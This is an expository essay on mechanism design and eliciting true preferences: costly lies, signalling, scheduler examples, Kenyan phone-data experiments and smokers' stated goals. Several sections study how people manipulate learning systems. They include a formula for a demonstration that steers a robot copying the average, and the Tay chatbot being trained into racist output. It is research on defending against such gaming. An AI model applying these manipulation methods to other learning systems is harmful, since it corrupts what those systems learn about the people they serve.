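Each report is in effect a bet on the seller's prediction. A buyer who values the product at $10 and says so pays $7.50 nine times in ten and $32.50 otherwise, which averages $10. A buyer who values it at $20 and says so pays $20 on average. If she reported $10 instead, her report would usually not match the prediction, and she would pay $30 on average. Both types therefore do best by reporting honestly, but the seller takes all but a cent of what the product is worth to them.

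The scheme works even if the prediction is barely better than a coin toss, as long as the bets are large enough. Suppose the prediction is right 51 percent of the time and a buyer reports $10. The seller would pay her $480 if the prediction agreed with her report and charge her $520 if it didn't. In theory, then, almost any correlation between behavior and preferences could make people honest, but people who told the truth would have to take enormous gambles.

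The scheme would fail if the buyer could walk away after seeing the bill, because she would not pay $520 for something worth $10 to her. It would also fail if she learned the prediction before reporting, because she would choose the report that minimized her payment.

Lobel and colleagues set the design aside because it isn't credible. The buyer can't verify a secret prediction, and in the first set of payments the seller earns $25 more by claiming that her prediction contradicted the buyer's report, whatever the report was. A scheduler that kept the library logs secret could arrange similar bets over quiet hours, and the flatmates would have to trust its account of what the logs contained. If the seller discloses her prediction before the buyer reports, she has no reason to lie about it. Her price already earns the most given her real prediction, so claiming a different one could only lower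 her expected revenue.

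## When is acting out a false preference too expensive to be worth it?

Checking behavior can also deter lies without secret predictions or large bets, because acting out a false preference takes effort. Suppose a high claim would get Ruth extra hours worth 10 to her each month, but the scheduler accepts it only if her library record supports it. Walking to the library takes effort worth 6, and the quiet there is worth 4, so each walk leaves her 2 worse off. If the scheduler requires four walks, she loses 8 to gain 10, so lying is worthwhile. If it requires six, she would lose 12, so she does better to be honest.

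By lying, Ruth loses only what she gives up by not behaving as she would like, which is less than the full effort of the walks. Quiet is worth 8 to Ines, so she gains 2 from every walk and loses nothing by meeting the requirement. If quiet were worth 5 to Ruth, she would lose only 1 on each pretended walk, and even nine walks would not deter her. The people hardest to deter are therefore those whose true preferences are close to the ones they claim.

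### How to steer a system that copies the average

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to a robot that serves several people with different preferences. Each person first does some work herself, which earns her a reward and shows the robot what she likes. The robot then tries to maximize the sum of everyone's payoffs. A second paper with the same title (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) developed the analysis later that year.

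Both papers attack a common method of learning from demonstrations. The method describes behavior by its features, such as hours of quiet or hours of music, and assumes that people usually choose what they like but make random mistakes. It then finds the preferences that best explain all the demonstrations together. A robot that acts on those preferences will, on average, produce as much of each feature as the average demonstration contained.

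Suppose the scheduler sets the number of quiet evenings a week for the whole flat by copying the flatmates' average. Ines wants four, and the other three flatmates each spend three evenings quietly. If she spends four evenings quietly, the average is 3.25. If she spends all seven quietly, it is exactly four. In general, when N people give demonstrations, person i should choose the demonstration τᵢ that minimizes

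‖ φ(τᵢ) − ( N φ* − Σ φ(τⱼ) ) ‖².

Here φ(τ) lists how much of each feature a demonstration contains, φ* is the list Ines wants the robot to produce, and the sum covers everyone else's demonstrations. She multiplies the average she wants by the number of people, subtracts what the others have contributed, and gives the demonstration closest to the remainder. If she wanted five quiet evenings, the formula would give eleven, but a week has only seven evenings, so she would show seven.

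Fickinger and colleagues show that a standard optimization program can quickly find a manipulative demonstration, though some researchers had hoped this would be too hard to compute. However, the manipulator has to know how the system learns and what everyone else has shown it, which is easier among flatmates than among thousands of strangers.

The first paper tested the attack in a simulated 5-by-6 grid with three features and demonstrations of 40 steps. One simulated person valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0. Her honest route was her best response when the other person cared only about the first feature, but the program found a better one when the other person cared only about the third.

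### How much the demonstration has to matter

If a demonstration has no consequences of its own, it is just another kind of vote, and Gibbard's theorem applies. Fickinger and colleagues therefore give those consequences a weight b. Each person chooses the demonstration that maximizes

b × (its value to her) + (the expected value to her of what the robot does next).

They call a mechanism collegial if people earn enough of their reward through their own actions. They state that if each step of behavior is worth a whole number between 0 and M, honesty is the best policy under every mechanism when b > M. For other values, their bound is b > M/d, where d is the smallest possible difference in value between the person's best step and a less valuable one.

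The first bound holds because two different whole numbers differ by at least 1, so a person who gives a false demonstration loses at least b. If the robot's response can be worth at most M to her, and b > M, she always loses more than she gains. But the limit of M holds only if the robot acts once. Over T steps, the response could be worth up to T × M, and she may need only one false step to lie.

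For example, suppose the scheduler observes ten evenings in the flat and then chooses one activity for the next ten. An evening of music is worth 2 to Ruth, a film 1 and quiet 0, so M is 2. The scheduler copies whatever most flatmates did on the last observed evening and breaks ties at random. That evening, two of the others study quietly and one watches a film. If Ruth plays music, quiet wins and she gets 0 from the next ten evenings. If she joins the film, film and quiet tie, and she can expect a total of 5 from those evenings. With b = 3, she loses only 3 by acting falsely that evening, so lying leaves her better off even though b is greater than M.

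The length of the robot's response must therefore enter any bound that covers every mechanism. When actions have predictable results, b > T × M is enough for whole-number values. Otherwise b > T × M/d is enough, if d is the smallest loss from any demonstration that is worse than her best. (Someone with two equally good demonstrations could still choose between them strategically.)

The first paper's result does include the number of choices observed. In one of its mechanisms, the robot observes each person make T choices, treats her most frequent choice as her vote, and then acts once. To change her vote, she would have to choose falsely at least half the time. Suppose her favorite option is worth 4 and the others are worth at most 3. Nine choices are then enough to keep her honest, because she would have to make at least five false ones, losing at least 1 on each, while the robot's single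 action could gain her at most 4.

The same reasoning covers both papers. If a lie requires k false acts that each cost at least d, and the system then takes n actions worth at most M each, lying cannot pay when

b × k × d > n × M.

| False acts a lie requires | System acts once | System acts T times |
|---|---|---|
| One | b > M/d | b > T × M/d |
| Half of T | b > 2M/(T × d) | b > 2M/d |

If a person has to fake half the record to mislead a system, and the system then acts for as long as it observed, the loss from faking and the gain from misleading the system both grow in proportion to the length of the record. A longer record therefore doesn't make lying more worthwhile. This makes a system that reads the whole record much harder to manipulate than one that a single act can sway.

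Lying is still worthwhile when the decision matters far more than the behavior the system observed. If the scheduler observed Ruth for a month and then fixed her hours for a year, her lie would be worth 120, and she would be willing to take as many as 59 pretended walks that month. If the scheduler checked her record every month, six walks a month would still deter her.

### From a third to a ninth

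Even a b below the bound can reduce the number of people who have a reason to lie. In the second paper's example, three people choose among three options by plurality vote, and a random draw settles ties. Each person's values for the options add up to 1. In an ordinary vote, a third of all possible sets of values give a person a reason to vote falsely in some situation. If she also experiences the option she votes for, and this matters as much to her as the group's choice (b = 1), the share falls to a ninth.

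A lie helps only if the other two people vote for her second and third choices. A vote for her favorite then creates a three-way tie, which is worth ⅓ to her on average, while a vote for her second choice makes it win. If her first and second choices are worth u₁ and u₂, she gains by lying when

u₂ − ⅓ > b (u₁ − u₂).

Someone with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would gain about 0.07 by lying in an ordinary vote. With b = 1, the lie would cost her 0.1, so she would be honest. The share of value sets that satisfy the inequality is 1/(3 + 6b), which confirms both of the paper's figures. It falls below 2 percent when b is 10 but never reaches zero, because someone who is almost indifferent between her top two options can lie at almost no cost. (The first paper gives one ninth as the amount by which the share falls, but by this calculation it falls by two ninths.)

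In the second paper's grid simulation, the strategic person does best by being honest once b exceeds about 100, and the total payoff from the robot's actions then rises significantly. This threshold can't be compared with the theoretical bounds, because the simulation measures her interest in the robot's actions by the squared distance from her target features rather than by what they are worth to her.

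Fickinger and colleagues also apply the idea to Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. The second paper argues that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive posts can have consequences. That is plausible, but people may also hide sincere opinions when their employer can see what they write.

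Honest behavior can also leave out information that the system needs. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total value, but neither person would choose it for herself. To address this, the second paper proposes rewarding each person for an option only the first time she chooses it, so she works down her list and reveals her whole ranking. The system still doesn't learn how strong her preferences are, so in the worst case, the total value of the best option can exceed that of the system's choice by a factor that grows a little faster than the square root of the number of options.

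### When a larger lie costs more

*The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2021) studies mechanisms in which a person of type t incurs a cost c(t, t′) to pass as type t′ and no cost to report honestly. Green and Laffont's partial verification is the special case where every lie has either zero or infinite cost. The cost can be psychological as well as money or effort. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) describes an experiment in which people reported more truthfully when the wording made a misreport an explicit lie.

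Even a small loss from acting out a false preference can deter lying if the mechanism already limits what a liar can gain. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a training method ε-strategyproof if no labeler can gain more than ε by misreporting. Under such a method, a lie is never worthwhile if acting it out would leave the labeler worse off by more than ε.

A designer may do best to let some people lie, as under partial verification. In an example from Kephart's (2017) master's thesis of the same title, a buyer inspects a crate of produce that may be fresh, decent or rotten. He wants to accept it unless it is rotten, and the seller gains 20 if he accepts. She can make decent produce look fresh, or rotten produce look decent, at a cost of 10. Making rotten produce look fresh costs 30.

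If the buyer accepts everything that looks at least decent, the seller will disguise rotten produce as decent and still gain 10. If he accepts only produce that looks fresh, she will disguise decent produce as fresh but won't disguise rotten produce. He then accepts exactly the crates he wants, but only because sellers of decent produce lie, and no rule that keeps sellers truthful achieves the same result.

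The revelation principle fails here because the two small lies cost 20 in total, while the large one costs 30. Suppose the designer can adjust payments but must leave each type exactly as well off as in the original mechanism. Kephart and Conitzer prove that the principle then holds if and only if, for any three types,

c(t, t″) ≤ c(t, t′) + c(t′, t″).

Without payments, the condition is much stricter. If t′ can pass as t″ at any finite cost, then passing as t′ must cost t at least as much as passing as t″. Any cost that rises with the size of the lie violates this condition. In the flat, nobody pays money and a larger exaggeration takes more walking, so the best rule may have to allow for exaggeration, as the scheduler did when it discounted claims under partial verification.

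Perez-Richet and Skreta show that a revelation principle still holds when lying is costly, if the rule also specifies the evidence, as in Strausz's remedy for partial verification. But Kephart points out that this doesn't help much in finding a good rule, because the designer still has to work out which evidence to request from each type.

### Who can afford to pretend

A flatmate with free afternoons can fake a library habit more easily than one with two jobs. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) study a system that must apply the same standard to two groups, one of which finds pretending harder. They find that the system wrongly rejects some members of that group and wrongly accepts some members of the other.

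Suppose a service offers places in a study room to people whose need for quiet is at least 0.5, and judges that need from their behavior. Everyone values a place equally, but people with spare time can raise their apparent need by up to 0.5 before the effort outweighs the benefit, while busy people can raise theirs by only 0.2. If the service requires an apparent need of 1, it judges people with spare time correctly but rejects busy people whose need is between 0.5 and 0.8. If it requires 0.7, it judges busy people correctly but accepts people with spare time whose need is as low as 0.2. If it requires anything in between, it makes both mistakes.

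Hu and colleagues show that subsidizing the disadvantaged group sometimes makes both groups worse off and benefits only the system. In the study-room example, suppose the service sets the standard at 0.7 because it is most concerned about rejecting busy people who need a place. If it then covers half of their costs, they can raise their apparent need by 0.4, so the service can raise the standard to 0.9 without rejecting any of them. A busy person with a need of 0.6 now spends three quarters of the value of a place to qualify, up from half. People with spare time also face the higher standard. The service benefits because it gives fewer places to people who don't need them.

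Other burdens have similar effects. *Equitable screening* (2024) concludes that payments and waiting each favor whichever group finds them easier to bear, and that a government can offset the bias by combining the two. *Screening with tolls and damages* (2025) points out that some burdens, such as a delay in medical treatment, hurt people with the greatest need most. If the scheduler required a month of library visits before giving newcomers any hours, the delay would hurt Ines more than Ruth.

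### Effort that benefits nobody

A signal can be reliable without burdening honest people. In biology, the Handicap Principle holds that a peacock's train is an honest sign of his quality because it is costly to produce. But *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that the cost to honest signalers has no effect on whether honesty is stable. Stability depends on how the extra costs and benefits of a stronger signal differ between honest signalers and cheats. An honest signal can even benefit its sender, as Ines's walks do.

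*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) supports this with an earlier laboratory experiment on 196 students. A sender could earn 1,200 forints by persuading a receiver that she was of high quality. In the condition designed to favor honesty, a strong signal cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more than a weak one, but high-quality senders only 200 more. Communication was very reliable in this condition even when high-quality senders received 100 forints for sending the strong signal. The difference in extra costs between the two types affected reliability much more than the amount honest senders paid.

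A designer who can't charge money may have to make honest people waste effort. *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2015) gives the example of an insurer who wants to cover only safe drivers and requires a driving test. A safe driver can get a good score with no effort and a perfect score with an effort of 10. A risky driver needs an effort of 15 for a good score and 30 for a perfect one. Insurance is worth 12 to the safe driver and 20 to the risky one. Without payments, the insurer has to require a perfect score, because the risky driver would make the effort to get a good one. The safe driver then puts in an effort of 10 to get insurance worth 12. If the insurer can charge 6 to anyone with a good score, the risky driver still stays away, and the safe driver is better off by 6 instead of 2. The insurer also keeps the fee, whereas the safe driver's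 effort benefited nobody.

The rule for dividing a scarce resource affects how much honest people must pay. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, study an estate too small to pay everyone's claims. Claiming each unit has a cost, which is at least as high for false units as for true ones. Honesty is a best choice if each false unit costs at least as much as the most it could add to the claimant's share, and each true unit costs no more than the least it could add.

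Under the proportional split, claiming an extra unit can add almost a full unit to a claimant's share or almost nothing, so the rule guarantees honesty only if proving a true claim is free. Zumer and colleagues find that a rule from a family based on the Talmud guarantees honesty over the widest range of costs. With four claimants, it does so if each true unit claimed costs at most a quarter of a unit to support and each false one costs at least three quarters. Honest claimants may still bear some cost, and stricter evidence requirements can raise the cost of true claims as well as false ones.

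Leaving part of the decision to chance can also reduce wasted effort. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) models people who can pay to inflate a signal of how much they deserve an item. In one example, two people compete for one item. Types run from 0 to 1, with higher types more common, and inflating a signal from 0 to 1 would cost as much as the item is worth. If the person with the higher signal always wins, the two people together waste about 15 percent of the item's value on average.

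Li and Qiu show that the designer should randomize when both people's types fall in a middle range, while giving the higher type a better chance. Suppose the range runs from 0.25 to about 0.94. Their formulas then imply that nobody in it gains by inflating her signal. A person of type 0.9 wins 71 percent of the time instead of 81 percent, but she is better off because she no longer spends 16 percent of the item's value on inflating her signal. The average waste falls to less than 4 percent, while the winner's average type falls only from 0.8 to 0.785. The best width depends on how much the designer values people's welfare relative to choosing the most deserving person.

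Li and Qiu find that when there are many people and many items, the designer should randomize around the cutoff, where people have the strongest reason to exaggerate. If the scheduler gave extra hours to everyone with six library visits, someone with five would have good reason to make a pointless sixth trip. It could instead let the chance of getting the hours rise gradually with each visit. Ruth gains 10 from the hours and loses 2 on each pretended walk, so each visit could raise her chance by up to 20 percentage points without making the walk worthwhile. Some of the hours would then go to flatmates who value quiet less than Ines does.

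## How do people behave once they know their behavior is being read?

The scheduler can remove the benefit of pretended walks only if it can predict how people will respond to its rule. Experiments show that people adapt to what they believe a system tracks, though they often guess wrong. They can also change some records much more easily than others.

Many developing countries decide which families get help by taking a census of household belongings, because incomes are hard to observe. A family with a flat-screen television looks richer, so it has a reason to deny owning one or to avoid buying one. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, looked for both responses in Indonesia. In randomly selected provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards to its census, which covered 25 million households.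 In a separate survey six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions, a drop that Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) put at 16 percent in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. The difference later faded. Television sales did not change, and neither did the number of SIM cards people reported or actually had.

The census question changed what people said but apparently not what they bought, which fits the idea that behavior is harder to fake than words. But the evidence on behavior is indirect. Sales figures don't show who owns a television, and a family could have hidden one it already had.

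### When a question changes the choice

Paying people for what they report about their behavior can distort that behavior. Suppose a student gets $1 for answering a multiple-choice question correctly, and then up to $3 for stating how likely she is to be right. The second payment is $3 × (1 − e²), where e is the gap between the probability she states and the outcome, which counts as 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong. She thinks the best answer has a 40 percent chance of being right, and she knows that another answer is wrong. If she gives the best answer and states her belief honestly, she can expect $2.68 in total. If she gives the answer she knows is wrong and states a probability of 0, she gets $3.

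Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, work out when a researcher can pay for honest answers without this side effect. She can always do so if she asks about a quantity of the form

X(a, θ) = u(a, θ) + d(θ),

where u is what the person earns from action a when the unknown facts are θ, and d doesn't depend on her action. She can also ask about a rescaled version of X. The student's chance of being right fits this form, so a different payment solves the problem. The researcher asks for the probability r at which the student would be indifferent between a lottery ticket and a prize for having been right. She then draws a number between 0 and 1 at random. If it is above r, the student gets a ticket that wins with that probability, and otherwise she wins the prize if her answer was right. Stating r honestly is best, and she expects more from the prize when she is more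 likely to be right, so she has no reason to choose a wrong answer.

For some questions, researchers can't pay people for honest answers without also giving them a reason to change their behavior. If a student earns money for each correct answer on a test, also paying her for an honest estimate of her chance of reaching a certain score gives her a reason to change some of her answers. Pęski and Stewart find payments that distort behavior in many published experiments. In a 2007 study by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund, people did arithmetic in groups of four, and in one version they earned money for it only if they came first. They also got a bonus for guessing their rank correctly, so someone with little hope of winning could do badly on purpose and guess that she came last.

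A scheduler would face a similar problem if it gave extra hours to flatmates whose library visits matched their forecasts. Ines could guarantee herself the reward by forecasting no visits and staying at home, and the scheduler would then have no visits to learn from.

### Liking songs to teach the system

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people adapt to a system that learns their tastes. They built a music player, recruited 750 people, and analyzed data from 657 of them. Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The researchers told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that the study was about what people in general like.

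Before the second session, one group was told that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. A third group was told neither. The player chose every song at random, so differences between the groups came from what participants believed about the system.

People who thought the system was tracking likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it was tracking listening time. (The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, but these averages imply 1.8.) The group given no information fell about halfway between, which suggests that people already assumed ratings mattered. People who believed listening time counted seemed to vary it more from song to song, but the difference was not statistically significant.

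Participants who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped three more within the first five seconds. They seem to have hurried through the songs to give the system more information, instead of listening to the ones they enjoyed.

Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that information about the system affected people more when they expected recommendations, as it should if people adapt to get better ones. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people who saw the message about listening time gave fewer ratings, even though the message didn't mention ratings. That makes simple obedience unlikely, but participants who only wanted to help the researchers might also have focused on whatever they thought the system noticed.

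Afterward, the researchers asked whether participants ever try to "talk" to the algorithms they use elsewhere or "hide" things from them. ChatGPT classified the written answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it counted 47 percent of participants as clearly adapting their behavior, 28 percent as not doing so and the rest as unclear. The 47 percent figure is rough, because its standard deviation across sessions was 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of such tactics, which may have encouraged people to report them.

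The answers show that some people give misleading signals to help the system and others to thwart it. One participant, like the person in the paperclip example, was trying to help. They hated a song by the band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk music. Another clicks "like" on videos they dislike and "dislike" on videos they like, so that YouTube can't work out what they want. A value learner that took each rating at face value would infer the wrong preferences for both of them.

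### What people in Nairobi could fake

People game a system when they change their behavior to change what it infers about them. Lenders in Kenya have to deal with gaming because their apps use phone records to decide who gets a loan. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a later version of their 2020 paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight studied gaming among 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded participants' phone use and paid them according to what it inferred.

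In some weeks, participants got the same payment however they used their phones, which showed their natural behavior. In other weeks, the app paid for one randomly chosen behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 cents) for each incoming call. The size of people's responses showed how hard each behavior was to fake. For someone without advanced technical skills, the estimates imply the following responses to a payment of one cent per unit:

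| Behavior | Extra units in a week |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | 29 |
| Texts received | 27 |
| Calls made | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 0.9 |
| Different people who text her | 0.2 |
| Seconds added to her average call | Almost none |

A person can send more texts cheaply and without anyone's help, but she needs others to cooperate if she wants to receive more calls or hear from more people. Averages and measures of variation were generally harder to fake than simple counts.

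According to the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the hardest behavior to fake was spending more time within half a kilometer of the study center. This suggests that records of where people go, such as Ruth's library visits, may be harder to fake than records of their messages. The exact estimate means little, though, because the statistical method treats a behavior as hard to fake unless the data show otherwise.

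People also differed in how easily they could fake. Faking was about twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of faking ability as for someone at the 10th. These differences matter more than the average amount of faking.

### One record, two explanations

Suppose half the people in a building value quiet at 0.8 and would naturally make six library visits a month, while the other half value it at 0.4 and would make two. If the scheduler rewards visits and everyone adds four, the groups make ten and six visits, so the scheduler can still tell them apart. But suppose only people with free afternoons add four, and they make up half of each group. Six visits could then come from a busy person who values quiet at 0.8 or from someone with free afternoons who values it at 0.4. Half of all records would show six visits, and the scheduler couldn't use them to determine who values quiet more.

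In older models of signaling, as Björkegren and colleagues explain, a strong signal can fully reveal a trait. In a 2019 paper, the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik showed that unobserved differences in the ability to fake reduce the information available in a market, an effect they called muddled information.

Discounting visits for exaggeration wouldn't solve the problem, because the scheduler can't identify who has free afternoons. It could learn more by rewarding visits less. If people with free afternoons added only two visits, the four kinds of people would make two, four, six and eight visits, and the scheduler could identify each kind. But if it then used that information to give people exactly the hours they should get, it would be rewarding visits more strongly, and the extra visits would return. The scheduler therefore has to commit in advance to using the record less than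 will seem best once the visits are recorded.

Ian Ball extended Frankel and Kartik's model to scores that combine several behaviors. He showed that the extended model has an equilibrium and examined how the outcome depends on the scorer's ability to commit. With several behaviors, a designer can shift weight from those that people fake easily toward those that are harder to fake.

### A rule that expects gaming

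Björkegren and colleagues use this reasoning to train prediction rules. They first measure each person's natural behavior x_i in weeks when nothing depends on it. They then pay for single behaviors at random rates to estimate the cost of faking. They assume the cost rises with the square of the change, so faking twice as much costs four times as much. If a rule pays β for each unit of a behavior, a person with cost c_i will add β/c_i units.

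Finally, they choose the rule that will predict best after people have responded to it. With one behavior, it minimizes the average of

( y_i − α − β(x_i + β/c_i) )²,

where y_i is what the designer wants to know and α is a fixed amount that everybody gets. A standard method leaves out β/c_i, because it assumes that people will go on behaving as they did before. When the rule is in use, the designer doesn't know who finds faking easy, so the calculation averages over the range of abilities in the training data.

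In the library example, a standard method would credit each person with 0.2 plus 0.1 per visit, which is exactly right for natural behavior. Once people knew the rule, those with free afternoons would add four visits and get 0.4 too much credit. The root-mean-square error would be 0.28. Ignoring the record and crediting everyone with the average value of 0.6 would reduce the error to 0.2. The method that accounts for gaming would give a larger fixed amount but only about 0.06 per visit. People with free afternoons would then add 2.4 visits, and the error would fall to 0.11.

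Many companies instead wait for people to game a rule and then retrain it on the new data. In the library example, the credit per visit would go from 0.1 to 0.05, then 0.08, then 0.06, and settle near 0.07, with an error only slightly above 0.11. But in a simulation with three behaviors, Björkegren and colleagues found that retraining was still swinging between two bad rules after a thousand rounds. Each new rule fitted the latest data well but failed when people responded to it. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining did almost as well as their method after about four rounds and then got worse. So a developer who retrains every few hours, as Cursor does, can't assume that frequent updates will solve the problem.

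Dropping every behavior that people can fake isn't ideal, because an easily faked behavior can still be informative. In the Kenyan data, the standard rule for predicting income paid 0.6 cents for each call made and deducted 0.4 cents for each text sent. The rule designed to account for gaming kept most of the payment for calls but reduced the deduction for texts to 0.1 cents. It also paid nothing for incoming texts, which the standard rule had rewarded, and deducted 0.1 cents for each evening text because evening texts were harder to manipulate.

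The difficult part is measuring how easily people can fake each behavior. Few developers can pay thousands of users to distort their behavior one habit at a time. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments, but the correlation between the guesses and the experimental estimates was only 0.30. In simulations, rules based on the guesses still did much better than standard ones for one target, and about as well for another.

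### Secret and published rules

In the last part of the experiment, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it inferred that a participant had a certain trait, such as a high income. Some participants learned only the trait. Others also saw the rule, written with whole numbers because focus groups had struggled with decimals, and could move sliders to see what different behavior would earn. Björkegren and colleagues compared what the app paid with what it would have paid if it had known the truth. These are the typical errors across all the traits:

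| Rule | Secret | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Expects gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent. Publishing the rule designed to account for gaming would result in an error 9.3 percent higher than keeping the standard rule secret, and 11 percent higher than keeping the gaming-adjusted rule secret. In the 2020 version of the paper, the first of these two figures was about 8 percent, based on only three traits.

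The difference between the two published rules is statistically significant across all the traits together but not for income alone. The stakes were a few dollars, and each challenge lasted a week, so people had little time to find better ways to game the rules. The phone records were also poor predictors to begin with, explaining about 3 percent of the variation in income or intelligence. Some of the other traits were phone habits, such as how many texts a person had sent in an earlier week. The percentages may therefore be quite different for a system that starts with more accurate information about its users or makes more important decisions.

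People still tried to game the rule when it was secret, but they often guessed wrong about what it rewarded. Participants who had to guess how a high earner uses a phone made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although these changes were too imprecise to be conclusive. Across all the traits, only 39 percent of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when the rule was secret, compared with 75 percent when it was published. The wrong guesses raised the standard rule's error only slightly compared with weeks without incentives.

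Secrecy protects a decision rule only until people work it out. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a man who spent several months studying a lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day. Enforcement can also reveal a rule. According to the 2020 version, vendors in Chile learned from inspections meant to stop the sale of an endangered fish how to avoid them. When Colombia's local officials learned how the government scored households for social programs, the resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

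Secrecy about how much each behavior counts may affect even people who know roughly what a system looks for. If they dislike risk, the uncertainty makes them less willing to put effort into changing their behavior. In Björkegren and colleagues' main model, people don't mind risk, so the uncertainty doesn't change their behavior on average.

A developer who expects the rule to leak, or who must by law explain the system, would do better to train it as if everyone knew the rule. In Kenya, training this way did not make the system perform worse while the rule was secret, and it halved the damage when the rule was public. The European Union's data protection law already requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

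Publishing a rule also helps people who want the system to infer their preferences correctly. If the scheduler's rule were secret, Ines might keep studying in a park, unaware that only library visits count. Cen and colleagues' participants gave more ratings when they thought ratings mattered, but the experiment didn't measure whether this got them better recommendations.

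## Does a gap between words and deeds show that someone lied?

People who don't know a system's rule, and so aren't responding to it, can still do the opposite of what they say. According to *Adult Smoking Cessation*, an analysis of a national survey, 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022. About 68 percent of smokers wanted to quit and 53 percent had tried in the past year, but fewer than 9 percent had recently succeeded. A value learner that relied only on purchases would classify more than 19 million people as having misstated what they wanted.

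A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Whether a smoker lied about her wishes therefore depends on what she believed about them when she spoke, and a receipt for cigarettes is only indirect evidence of that belief.

### Six reasons to buy another pack

Suppose a smoker named Nora tells her health insurer's AI system that she wants to quit. She has a reason to lie, because the insurer takes $20 a month off the premium of any smoker who says this. She keeps buying a pack a day. She may have lied, but there are five other possible explanations in which she was honest.

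| Explanation | What might be true of Nora | What the insurer could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | She likes smoking and wants the discount | Whether she says the same when no discount depends on it |
| Weakness of will | She wants to quit but gives in to cravings | Whether she would put money at risk to bind herself in advance |
| Mistake | She thinks nicotine patches are as harmful as cigarettes | Whether she tries them after learning that they aren't |
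| Lack of money or options | She can't afford patches or get to a clinic | Whether she uses them when they are free and nearby |
| Change of mind | She wanted to quit in January but no longer does | Whether her answer is different in March |
| Trouble finding words | She wants to stop smoking at home but not at parties | Which she picks from a list of specific plans |

More than one of these may be true of Nora, and most of the observations are ambiguous. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers an account where they could deposit their own money for six months. If they passed a urine test for nicotine at the end, they got the money back. Otherwise it went to charity. Only 11 percent accepted. The offer raised the share of smokers who passed the test by 3 percentage points, so if it affected only those who accepted, it got about 27 percent of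 them to quit.

Accepting such an offer is good evidence that someone wants to quit, because a person who planned to keep smoking would expect to lose her deposit. Refusing it is much weaker evidence that someone doesn't want to quit. Nora might refuse because she has no spare money, expects to fail, or thinks she can quit without it.

Distinguishing weakness of will from a change of mind is even harder. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only 20 percent did when they could choose again on the day. Weakness of will could explain this, but *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that people with steady preferences can also switch. Suppose that on the day a person has an 80 percent chance of preferring the unhealthy snack by 1 unit, and a 20 percent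 chance of having overeaten and preferring the healthy one by 5. In advance, the unhealthy snack is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 on average compared with the healthy one, so she orders the healthy one. On the day, she knows whether she has overeaten, so she switches four times out of five without any failure of self-control.

Strack and Taubinsky prove that this kind of explanation is almost always available. Suppose the options lie on a scale, and people like each option less the further it is from their favorite. An analyst who doesn't know what people learned in the meantime can then rule out steady preferences only if people who prefer one option to another in advance always prefer the other on the day. In one of their examples, people plan to divide a task equally between two days but do an average of 45 percent on the first. An analyst using these data to estimate how much weight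 people give the future relative to the present could get anywhere from 0.15 (extreme impatience) to 8.17 (extreme concern for the future), depending on what he assumes about how burdensome the work is and when people learn this. Knowing who accepted a binding commitment, such as the smokers' deposit, doesn't solve the problem.

In the published version of the paper, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show that an analyst can identify weakness of will if people can price the options in something whose value to them stays the same, such as money in the distant future. On many Sundays, the insurer could ask Nora for the smallest payment, due next year, that would persuade her not to smoke on Friday, and ask again each Friday. New information would raise her price on some Fridays and lower it on others. If her price were higher on average on Fridays than on Sundays, new information alone couldn't explain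 it.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, used experiments with smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones to separate impatient people from people whose preferences change over time. At least half the participants were consistent over time. An insurer that assumed everyone was weak-willed would therefore excuse some people who were not.

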